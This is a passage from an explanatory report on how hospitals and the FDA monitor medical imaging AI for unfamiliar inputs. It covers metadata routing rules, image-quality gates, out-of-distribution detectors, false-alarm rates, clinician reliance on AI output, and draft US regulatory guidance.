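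The hospital could also collect the missing evidence by asking specialists to read images from the new scanner and comparing their findings with the system's outputs. Ten correct outputs in a row would not be enough, because a system with a 26% error rate would produce such a run about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, 100 correct outputs in a row would put an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, provided that the images are independent and represent the patients who will be scanned on that machine.

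## What checks run in hospitals today?

Hospital software uses rules to decide which scans to send to which AI system. These rules are the simplest check on whether an image is within a system's validated scope. They use the file's header and don't analyse the image itself. Scanners save images in a standard format called DICOM, whose header has fields, or tags, for details such as the patient's age, the body part, the view and the scanner model. A rule might send a scan to a brain haemorrhage tool only if it is a CT scan of the head and the patient is at least 18.

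### Rules on the image file's metadata

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how such rules work at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its radiology department has developed 17 algorithms and runs them more than 10,000 times a week, mostly to outline organs, take measurements or process images. A program reads the tags of each new scan and starts the matching algorithm.

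One algorithm outlines the carotid arteries and the ring of arteries at the base of the brain. Its developers built it using only conventional CT scans. When Mayo Clinic introduced photon-counting CT, a newer type of scanner, the algorithm often crashed. Staff then had to draw the arteries by hand, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes.

Each crash looked different to the staff who reported it, and the team found the pattern only at its annual review in 2024. The new scanners often produce larger images and thinner slices, which the algorithm sometimes processed for over an hour before crashing. The team changed the rule to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. This was better than excluding every image from the new scanners, because many caused no trouble.

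These crashes were easy to notice because they produced no output. If the algorithm had drawn the wrong arteries instead, the computer would have recorded a successful run. Mayo Clinic relies on people to find such errors. For some algorithms, specialists correct the outlines before anyone uses them, and the team can study the corrections later.

The rules can also fail. Another algorithm, which maps nerve pathways on MRI scans, normally runs about 29 times a week. The team noticed from its weekly counts that the runs had dropped to zero. The text describing each series of images had changed, and the rule still matched only the old text. Weekly counts work less well for rarely used algorithms, because one that runs four times a week on average will have a week with no runs about once a year by chance.

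Mayo Clinic's software alerts the team when a metadata tag has a new value, such as an unfamiliar scanner model, or when a number falls outside its previous range. This is a simple form of OOD detection that uses metadata instead of images. The team can widen the limits once an algorithm has proved reliable with the new settings.

### Image-quality gates

Some products check the image itself and reject it if its quality is too low, since metadata can't show that a photograph is out of focus. Screening for diabetic retinopathy provides the clearest evidence of how these checks work, because some systems give a result without a specialist looking at the photographs.

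IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The system's quality check assesses whether four photographs show the right area of the retina with suitable focus, colour and exposure, and gives the operator the result within seconds. If the photographs remain poor, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils.

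About 65% of participants had four acceptable photographs on the first attempt, while 24% needed at least three more attempts. Of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis, 33 (4%) still had no gradable set of photographs. Ten of those 33 (30%) had retinopathy serious enough to refer, compared with 24% of the people whose photographs the system could grade.

The trial's sensitivity of 87% (173 of 198 diseased patients) leaves out these 33 people, whose photographs the system couldn't grade. If a clinic refers everyone with ungradable photographs, 183 of all 208 diseased patients (88%) will reach a specialist, along with 23 people who didn't need to go. If it sends them home instead, only 173 diseased patients (83%) will.

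A good photograph can still show a disease that the system was not trained to detect. Among the 819 people with gradable photographs, 11 had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 26 had retinal changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The system reported no referable retinopathy for 6 of the 11 and 13 of the 26. These results may have been correct, since the product is designed to detect only retinopathy, but a patient could take one to mean that their eyes are healthy.

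The trial's 4% rejection rate may not apply to other groups of patients. Cataracts made eyes harder to photograph, so clinics with more cataract patients should expect more rejections. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) has since studied the system in patients admitted to a specialist diabetes centre in Germany.

Checks that reject poor-quality images can cause more trouble in busy clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

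Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating when they believed the photographs showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections added delays because the system analysed the images on remote computers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

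The Thai figure is for rejected images, while the American figure is for people who still had no usable result after up to five more attempts. First attempts may have gone no better in the American trial, since 35% of participants needed at least one retry. Extra time and eye drops helped most of them, but a nurse with a long queue may not be able to offer either.

A quality gate can also cause more specialist referrals than the disease itself. Suppose the gate rejects photographs from 20 of 100 patients, and the system finds disease in 8 of the other 80. The clinic then refers 28 patients, 20 of them only because their photographs failed the quality check. A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. It reports that 31.5% needed referral for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight,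 but this total does not show how many referrals the gate caused.

A photograph that is too poor for an AI system to read may still be good enough for a person. Before the Thai clinics had the system, nurses sent photographs to ophthalmologists, who usually replied within one or two weeks. Clinics could send rejected photographs to ophthalmologists in the same way, so that patients would have to travel only if a specialist couldn't read their images either.

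### A learned detector tested on NHS images

Quality gates check for specific faults, whereas a learned OOD score can respond to anything that makes an image unusual. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, tested such a score alongside two commercial products for chest X-rays. The retrospective study used 898 stored images from one large NHS trust and 564 from another, and did not affect patients. Some of the researchers were from Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

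The platform keeps the images inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a shared dashboard. It doesn't need access to the inner workings of the commercial products. The researchers extracted features with RAD-DINO, Microsoft's foundation model for chest X-rays. Principal component analysis reduced these to 27 uncorrelated combinations, which kept 88% of the variation.

The detector measured how unusual each image was using Hotelling's T², which for a single image is the squared Mahalanobis distance. An image that differs from the average by one standard deviation on all 27 combinations scores 27. The detector flagged any image that scored above 53.3, which was 78 of the 898 images (8.7%) from the first trust.

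However, the researchers set this threshold using the same 898 images, so the method itself largely determined how many the detector would flag. They drew 1,000 random samples from the images, with repeats allowed, and for each sample found the score that 10% of its images exceeded. They then chose a threshold higher than 95% of those 1,000 scores. This procedure should flag about 76 of 898 images, whether none of the X-rays are faulty or hundreds are.

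The threshold is more informative than the number of flags. If the 27 combinations had followed normal distributions, only about two of the 898 images would have scored above 53.3. The collection had many more extreme images than that, which is a good reason to set the threshold from real data. A hospital could set it once using reference images and apply it unchanged to new ones. The number of flags could then rise if the images changed.

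The researchers report that 90% of the flagged images had true quality problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%. Of those 66 images, 43 showed poor positioning, 16 showed implants or medical devices and 12 had artefacts, with some images in more than one group. A radiographer can often correct poor positioning by taking another X-ray, but the new image would still show an implant.

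The study doesn't report how many of the 820 unflagged images had the same problems, so the share of faulty images the detector caught is unknown. The researchers also didn't check whether the two products made more mistakes on the flagged images. They chose the X-rays partly by whether they contained artefacts, so the collection may not resemble a hospital's ordinary workload.

### Monitoring the products' outputs

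FAMOS also monitored how often each product reported each finding. For every X-ray, a statistical model estimated the probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. A control chart then added up evidence that the odds of a positive output had doubled:

positive output: add log(2 / (1 + p))

negative output: add log(1 / (1 + p))

If p is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.095. Ten X-rays with one positive output therefore lower the total by 0.26, while ten with two positive outputs raise it by 0.43. If p is 40%, perhaps because the patient is elderly, a positive output is less surprising and adds only 0.36. A second chart tested for a halving of the odds.

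Most findings remained stable. The charts for one product signalled an increase in one type of lung opacity and decreases in two findings related to the aorta. Those for the other product signalled an increase in masses in the middle of the chest. The researchers gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. If each product had 20 findings, for example, there would be 80 charts and about four expected false alarms, so the four signals may not reflect any real change.

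The results for images and outputs come only from the first trust, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers did not extract the second trust's data in time. A hospital investigating an incident two months later would also be too late to retrieve the data, so the researchers recommend keeping it for longer.

Both trusts reported how often clinicians agreed with the products. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions, and could accept an output only if they agreed with all of its findings. At the first trust, the agreement rate among experienced reporting radiographers showed no clear trend. At the second, the estimated rate among senior trainee radiologists rose from about 70% to 83% over the ten sessions.

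The researchers suggest that growing agreement could indicate automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine. It could also mean that the readers had learned when the product was reliable. The study had no independent diagnoses to distinguish between these explanations. No reader's results crossed the limits for a significant change, and one of the four at the second trust agreed with the product less often over time.

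### Do commercial products include learned detectors?

IDx-DR, an authorised product, uses an AI-based quality check to detect particular faults in retinal photographs. The check does not test more generally whether a patient or disease is unfamiliar. Manufacturers may use broader detectors without describing them publicly, so it is unclear how many commercial products have one.

Researchers are also developing checks that hospitals could run alongside commercial products. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) proposes using an ensemble of models to monitor a tool that detects brain haemorrhages, so that doctors know how much confidence they can have in each result.

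FAMOS did not test what happens when staff act on a learned detector's flags, so it doesn't show that the detector prevents harm. A prospective study could run the detector for every patient but show its flags to staff at only some hospitals, then compare missed diagnoses, delays and repeat scans between the two groups. Counting flagged images would not be enough, because radiographers might have noticed many of the same faults themselves.

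### What radiology departments monitor

The Royal College of Radiologists published guidance on monitoring AI products in March 2026. It does not mention OOD detectors, and most of its recommendations need only records and regular audits. It sets out four steps:

1. List every AI product in the department, including its software version and installation date. British law has required such a list since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays.
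2. Decide what to monitor, including how staff use the product, whether it receives all the right images and how accurate it is.
3. Collect data on accuracy, disagreements with radiologists, processing failures and changes in the patient population. Compare results across scanners and versions of the image-processing software.
4. Investigate problems, contact the supplier and report safety incidents.

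The guidance gives the example of a product that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. If its disagreement rate with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, the department could review the cases in which they disagreed and monitor the product more closely. But if each audit covered only 100 X-rays, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. With 1,000 in each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

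The department can also begin with an audit that hides the product's results from clinicians, so that they don't yet influence anyone's care. Experts then review the cases where the product and the radiologist disagreed to find out which was right. This shows how many collapsed lungs the product might have helped radiologists find.

Along with the mammography upgrade in Scotland, the guidance describes an update to an AI product that measures lung nodules on CT. When an audit ran the old and new versions on the same scans, they found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change follow-up. A detector that examines only the images could not have detected this, because the images had not changed. The department had to check the product's version and compare its outputs.

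For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists from Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI product, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage of validation. The researchers had approached radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring may have been less common elsewhere.

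The most common method was to manually compare the product's results with radiologists' reports. One radiologist used software to extract diagnoses from the reports, which made it possible to check many more cases. Chow and colleagues found little use of statistical methods such as monitoring the input images. They suggest that the committees overseeing AI may lack people with the necessary technical skills.

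The radiologists said lack of time was the main difficulty. Some departments ask doctors to click a button when they agree or disagree with a result, but not everyone does. One radiologist pointed out that people "often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose a product makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and doctors report 60% of the errors but only 10% of the correct results. The department would then have 30 reported errors among 125 responses, so the error rate would appear to be 24% instead of 5%.

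Hospitals have had more help since those interviews. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) cites Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry for monitoring products in use, and the college's quality programme for departments that use AI. The paper recommends that departments without data scientists test a product on representative local cases before installing it. Staff can then track the number of alerts, how often radiologists reject the results, and changes to scanners or protocols.

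Most of these methods depend on a radiologist also reading the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that departments could no longer compare the two readings if AI systems reported normal X-rays on their own. It suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of those X-rays instead. If one in 200 "normal" reports were wrong, a sample of 100 would have only a 39% chance of including an error. The department would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

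## How many false alarms follow, and what do clinicians do with them?

Most images in a hospital are ordinary, so even a good out-of-distribution (OOD) detector mostly flags images that the system can handle. Suppose a radiology department reads 500 images a day, five of them OOD. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector. The lower threshold catches 80% of OOD images and wrongly flags 5% of the others, while the higher one catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%.

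| Images per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images flagged | 4 | 2.5 |
| OOD images missed | 1 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 25 | 5 |
| All flags | 29 | 7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 34% |

Over 20 working days, the lower threshold catches 30 more OOD images and raises about 400 more false alarms, or roughly 13 per extra image caught.

The share of right flags depends on how common OOD images are. If q is the share of images that are OOD, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other images that it wrongly flags, then:

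share of flags that are right = s × q / (s × q + f × (1 − q))

In the example, q is 1%. If a new scanner starts producing half of the department's images and the detector catches 80% of that scanner's images, 94% of flags at the lower threshold will be right, but by then staff may have spent months learning to ignore flags.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the outliers

The department can't really choose from such a table, because nobody knows in advance what the OOD images will look like. Developers have plenty of familiar images, so they usually set the threshold to accept 95% of those. This fixes the false alarms at about 25 a day but doesn't control how many OOD images the detector catches. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that under this rule, detectors on a general benchmark accepted between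 60% and 96% of outliers. At those rates, the department would catch at most two of its five daily OOD images, and at most about 7% of its flags would be right.

They propose learning the threshold during use:

1. At first, an expert reviews every image and records whether it is an outlier.
2. The software uses the outliers found so far to estimate what share each possible threshold would miss, and adds a margin for uncertainty.
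3. It picks the highest threshold for which the estimate plus the margin stays below a limit, such as 5%.
4. Experts keep reviewing all flagged images and a random sample of the rest. If they sample one in ten, each outlier in the sample counts as ten.

The margin drops below 5 percentage points only after experts have found about 15,500 outliers, according to the paper's formula with 95% confidence and 100 possible thresholds. At five outliers a day, this would take the department more than eight years, and experts would have to review every image until then. The guarantee also assumes that the kinds of outliers don't change.

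In *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) avoid the expert reviews by refining a detector with the unlabelled images it receives in use. They report large improvements on three types of medical images. Without labels, a hospital still can't measure how many outliers the detector misses.

Choosing the threshold based on workload is more practical. If staff can review ten false alarms a day, the threshold should flag about 2% of ordinary images. The hospital can check that rate without any outliers, but it needs enough ordinary images. If a hospital collects 19 and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, the detector will wrongly flag 5% of new ordinary images on average, but about one in seven hospitals that did this would get a rate above 10%. With 999 images and a threshold at the 50th-highest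 score, the average is the same, but nearly every hospital would get a rate between 3.5% and 6.5%.

Olsson and colleagues used conformal prediction to flag unreliable prostate biopsies. The method's best-known guarantee holds on average for calibration sets of any size, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use sets that are too small.

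Showing that serious errors are rare takes even more data. A hospital needs at least 299 severe cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate in such cases is below 1%, and more if it tests several claims at once. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) found enough evidence to support an overall error limit of 5% in two of three imaging settings. None of the three had enough severe cases to support a 1% limit for those cases, even if there had been no errors.

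### Checking the threshold at each site

Ordinary images can score differently at another hospital. If they score half a standard deviation higher on average, a threshold that flagged 5% of them at the first site will flag nearly 13% at the second. The department's false alarms would rise from 25 to about 62 a day.

*SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough recordings, reports a Mahalanobis distance threshold whose F1 score fell from 82.0% on validation recordings to 34.3% on test recordings from the same dataset. The reference was built from the validation recordings, so their distances were misleadingly low. On the test recordings, real coughs had an average distance of 44.7, above the threshold of 39.5, so the system rejected many of them. The distances still ranked real coughs and false detections fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86. A hospital that buys a detector with a good AUROC can therefore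 still end up with a useless threshold if it doesn't check the threshold on its own images.

### What to do with a flagged image

When the detector flags a scan, a hospital can withhold the AI system's output, show it with a warning, send the case to a person or alert the supplier. The drawbacks of each option depend on whether the system is a triage tool, a second reader that gives an opinion alongside a radiologist's, or an autonomous system that reports without a radiologist.

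| Response | Triage tool | Second reader | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | An urgent scan waits its normal turn | The patient gets one reading instead of two | The patient has no result |
| Show it with a warning | The warning may come too late, when someone opens the scan | The radiologist has to weigh a doubtful opinion | There may be no specialist to judge it |
| Send the case to a person | Flagged scans delay others on the list | Each flag costs an extra reading | Each flag costs a reading that the system was meant to save |

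If a reading takes five minutes, 29 flags take almost two and a half hours a day. For an autonomous system, that is a small workload, because people would otherwise have to read all 500 images. For a second reader, it adds to the radiologists' normal work. In triage, flags also delay other patients. With one radiologist on duty, ten flagged scans at the top of the list would delay a patient with a brain haemorrhage by 50 minutes.

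Alerting the supplier makes sense when there are many more flags than usual, although it doesn't help the patient whose image was flagged. The department expects about 29 flags a day, give or take 5, so 50 in one day would be a good reason to call and ask whether a scanner's software has changed.

Whether to show or withhold an output depends on how much wrong outputs mislead doctors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study, dermatologists classified 24 images before and after seeing AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, advice improves accuracy overall if less than about 30% of it is wrong. A hospital might therefore show outputs for images from a new scanner if most are likely to be right, but withhold them for images of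 a disease the system never learned, since few would be correct.

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is more accurate than the system. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of severe lung injury, the AI system was uncertain about 20.8% of chest X-rays. Physicians were more accurate on those, at 69.8% compared with 59.6%, but still got three in ten wrong. The system was more accurate on the 5.6% of X-rays that physicians were uncertain about, at 79.4% compared with 62.6%.

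The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a larger example from breast screening, in which AI reads a mammogram alone only when its prediction is certain. This happened for 38% of mammograms. Radiologists' workload fell to 61.9% of its usual level, while recall and cancer detection rates hardly changed. But younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so the workload reduction was uneven.

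The value of a review also depends on how common the disease is. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Stanford researchers ran five networks alongside an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 head CT scans and counted how many networks agreed with the tool on each scan. This method checks for errors and is not an OOD detector. When the tool reported no bleeding, the researchers called for a review only if all five networks disagreed.

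At a prevalence of 30%, these reviews would improve accuracy by 3.4% with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, they would improve it by only 0.41% with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, or roughly two corrected outputs for every seven needless reviews. Reviewing doubtful reports of bleeding was worthwhile at every prevalence tested. The calculation assumes that radiologists always get the reviewed scans right, and the study didn't test any radiologists.

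### Do warnings change what people do?

*Warnings and Endorsements* directly tested a warning about unfamiliar inputs, but with online participants rather than clinicians. Participants adjusted an AI system's predictions by similar amounts for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although ideally they would have adjusted more for unfamiliar ones. For instance, if the right adjustment is 20 for unfamiliar inputs and 2 for familiar ones, someone who always adjusts by 11 will be off by 9 every time.

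Warnings on unfamiliar inputs brought participants 35% closer to the best possible prediction. Endorsements, which marked familiar inputs, brought them 28% closer, and using both brought them 49% closer. The warnings depended on whether the input values were outliers, so participants had good reason to trust them. In the radiology department, 25 of every 29 warnings would be false alarms, and staff might respond differently.

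Without warnings, people may not notice that an input is unfamiliar. *You'd Better Stop!*, by Chiang and Yin (2021), examined how people rely on machine learning when inputs shift. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) found that lay people predicting whether defendants would reoffend agreed with the AI less often on out-of-distribution cases than on in-distribution ones, but agreed with it more often on out-of-distribution cases when guessing people's professions from short biographies.

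Telling people how confident a system is has had mixed effects. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when told that the system wasn't confident, in an experiment with 175 adults. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%.

People can learn to correct for misleading scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants repeatedly predict whether an AI system was right, and they learned to do so even when high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong. A radiologist who sees a few genuine OOD images a week, and may not hear for months which diagnoses were right, has far less experience to learn from.

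There still seems to be no direct clinical evidence on OOD warnings, but reader studies have tested related questions, such as the effect of showing uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, published in 2026, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines, which neither measure shows.

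*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a display of the AI's certainty about breast lesions. Radiologists saw it only with a heatmap, so its own effect is unknown. The certainty measure also didn't cover OOD images. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a research team is using eye-tracking to study how radiologists search an image when the AI is uncertain.

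Other experiments show how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway readers, which a warning would have to overcome. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. This suggests sending flagged cases to senior radiologists, although even they would probably do better if they made a diagnosis before seeing the output.

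### Does an unflagged image look safe?

Most of the system's errors would still be on unflagged images. If it is again wrong on 5% of familiar images and 20% of OOD ones, it would be wrong each day on about 24 of the 471 images that pass the lower threshold and about two of the 29 flagged images. If doctors were reassured by the missing flag and overlooked an additional 10% of those 24 errors, the harm would outweigh the benefit of correcting both errors on flagged images.

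Mammography provides some evidence that such reassurance is dangerous. AI tools mark suspicious areas, so a cancer that the tool misses may have no mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it at least six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less closely when using AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

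The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would accept, and no case was labeled as OOD or as within scope. The experiment therefore can't show how much a missing OOD flag would reassure doctors. It does show that when software doesn't mark a cancer, experienced readers can miss it even if they would otherwise have found it.

A more elaborate check can be falsely reassuring too. In the Stanford test, all five networks agreed with the haemorrhage tool on 1,617 scans, which the researchers treated as a reason for more confidence. The tool was wrong on 138 of these scans (8.5%), which made up almost a quarter of all its errors. It was mostly wrong because the bleeding was very faint or something else closely resembled it.

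Marking inputs as familiar helped people in the online experiment because the predictions for those inputs needed smaller adjustments. A green tick on a scan could mislead doctors if they read it as confirmation of the diagnosis. To check for this, a hospital could ask other radiologists to reread a random sample of unflagged images without seeing the AI output. Tracking how often doctors agree with the system wouldn't be enough, since the rising agreement at one trust in FAMOS could have reflected either better judgement or growing complacency.

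## What do United States regulators ask for?

In its general guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to name the scanners a product works with, describe any checks on incoming images and list known limitations. It also sets out what a plan for monitoring the product after installation should contain. An OOD detector could help with several of these tasks, but the FDA does not ask for one and leaves the method to the manufacturer.

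The FDA's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. In FDA guidance, "should" means something is recommended, not required, so even after the guidance is final, manufacturers could take another approach that satisfies the law.

### What the law requires

Software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device in the United States. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if it isn't intended to analyse medical images, as Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the condition about images is in the statute.

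Manufacturers of such devices must give adequate directions for use. They must also test the design under real or simulated conditions of use, control changes to it, and look for the causes of faults. Since February 2026, most of these quality rules have come from the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its old rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions, but they can report a malfunction only if somebody notices it.

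When the FDA authorises a new type of device, it can set binding rules, called special controls, that later products of that type must also meet. The labelling rule for digital pathology software is one example. The FDA could require an OOD detector for a particular type of device in the same way.

### Compatible scanners and known limitations

In the draft, the FDA recommends that the label list the compatible scanners, or give a specification that scanners must meet, along with the acceptable imaging protocols. Hospitals can write a rule that checks each image's header against the list. A specification is looser because it can allow a scanner on which nobody has tested the product. But a list of models would not have caught the Scottish mammography upgrade, which changed only the machines' software.

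The FDA also recommends testing a product at sites that did not supply its development data, and suggests that three geographically diverse American sites may be enough. It recommends that manufacturers report results separately for different patient groups, sites and types of equipment, but these groups can be small unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. If one scanner supplied images of only 20 cancers and the product found 18, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

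The label should also describe every known limitation, even one too minor for a formal warning. The FDA's example is a rare form of a disease that appeared in only a few training patients. Users may benefit from knowing this when the product suggests that diagnosis. But manufacturers can list only the limitations they know about. The FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

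An appendix to the draft describes an imaginary product that screens recordings of the heart's electrical activity for "Disease X". The product works with four types of recorder and shows an error message if a recording fails its quality checks. Its indications for use allow its use on patients with pacemakers, even though its validation study excluded them.

The product's summary discloses this exclusion but doesn't state whether the quality checks would reject a recording from an excluded patient. It lists wrong results for unsupported patients or equipment as a risk, to be controlled through testing and labelling. An OOD detector might catch the recording, but asking whether the patient has a pacemaker would be simpler.

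### Checks on incoming images

The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe any quality-control algorithm a product uses to check its inputs, and explain how the algorithm suits the intended patients and setting. This includes algorithms that use AI or come from another company, so it would cover an out-of-distribution detector. The recommendation doesn't apply to products without such a check.

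The FDA also warns that these checks can make a product look more accurate than it is. In its example, two smartphone products use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more images as poor quality. If many of the rejected images are simply difficult cases, that product will score better on the images it accepts. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming the model would recognise 160 of 200 images of the disease if it analysed them all.

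| | Stricter check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected by the check | 40 | 10 |
| Accepted and recognised | 150 | 155 |
| Sensitivity on accepted images | 94% | 82% |
| Sensitivity if rejected images count as missed | 75% | 78% |

The FDA recommends reporting how many images the check rejects and repeating the analysis as if the model had got them all wrong. In the example, the repeated analysis reverses the ranking.

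Such an analysis would also be useful for OOD detectors, since a detector can improve a product's apparent accuracy by rejecting difficult images. But the worst case can be too pessimistic for a clinic where a specialist promptly reviews every rejected image. A manufacturer could report both figures, along with the results of those reviews.

The draft's section on cybersecurity comes closer to recommending a general check for unfamiliar inputs. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider strict checks that data match "expected patterns", to protect against attackers who alter inputs to deceive a model. An OOD detector could be one of these checks, although an attacker who understood the detector might be able to design an image that passes it.

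If a product shows users an OOD score or warning, the manufacturer should explain it in the label. The FDA notes that badly designed explanations can seriously mislead people, and recommends testing them with the intended users. A test of an OOD warning could measure whether radiologists correct more of the product's errors when they see the warning and miss more when they don't.

### Monitoring after installation

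In the draft, the FDA uses "data drift" to mean differences between the data a product receives in use and the data used to develop it. The agency notes that the systems supplying the data can change in ways users may not notice. A monitoring plan may include methods for detecting changes in performance and their possible causes, such as shifts in the input data, the patients or how common a disease is. It may also describe how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users.

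Whether a manufacturer must have such a plan depends on how the product reaches the market:

- Many products use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for these products unless it is a special control for that type of device.
- For a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, the FDA may make a monitoring plan a special control.
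- For the highest-risk devices, it may make a plan a condition of approval.

Under the manufacturer's plan for the imaginary Disease X product, software calculates the product's performance every six months and emails the manufacturer and the hospital if the result is outside the expected range. If an update to a recorder made the product less accurate the day after a calculation, nobody would get an email for almost six months. Monitoring the recordings for drift might reveal the change sooner, because it doesn't need confirmed diagnoses.

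However, checking whether each recording is unfamiliar would not detect a prevalence shift. The hospital would instead need to track how often the product gives a positive result or how often follow-up tests confirm it.

After finding a problem, the manufacturer may need to change the product. A predetermined change control plan lets it get FDA permission for specific changes in advance, so that it doesn't need a new review each time. For example, a mammography company could plan how it would reset and test its threshold after a scanner update, as Kheiron had to do in Scotland. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is final guidance, unlike the draft on AI devices.

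### When will the draft become final?

The FDA published its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 1 October 2026. They include finalising the draft within 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft was therefore still not final almost 21 months after its release.

The FDA now counts the final version among its top priorities. It was previously on the agency's B-list, which is for documents the FDA will publish if it has the resources. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, had also announced at an industry conference that a final version was planned, according to MedTech Dive. But a place on the priority list doesn't guarantee publication, since the new list includes one document left over from last year.

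The FDA may also ask for less in the final version. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, described plans to eliminate at least half of its guidance documents on software and digital health. He wanted AI regulation to move in a "deregulatory direction" but stressed monitoring after products go on sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*. By August, Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner, so the final text may not reflect Makary's plans.

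### What the FDA is studying

The FDA treats OOD detection as a research problem. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a programme with three projects: detecting OOD inputs, monitoring data drift and performance, and evaluating AI models across several sites. The FDA-led study of control charts for radiology images by Zamzmi and colleagues is an example of such research.

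The FDA says that a model can produce unexpected outputs when it is given data unlike any used in its development. The agency has a research project on this problem and intends the resulting tools to help clinicians, patients and manufacturers. The tools could eventually inform new requirements, but the project does not oblige any manufacturer to use a detector.

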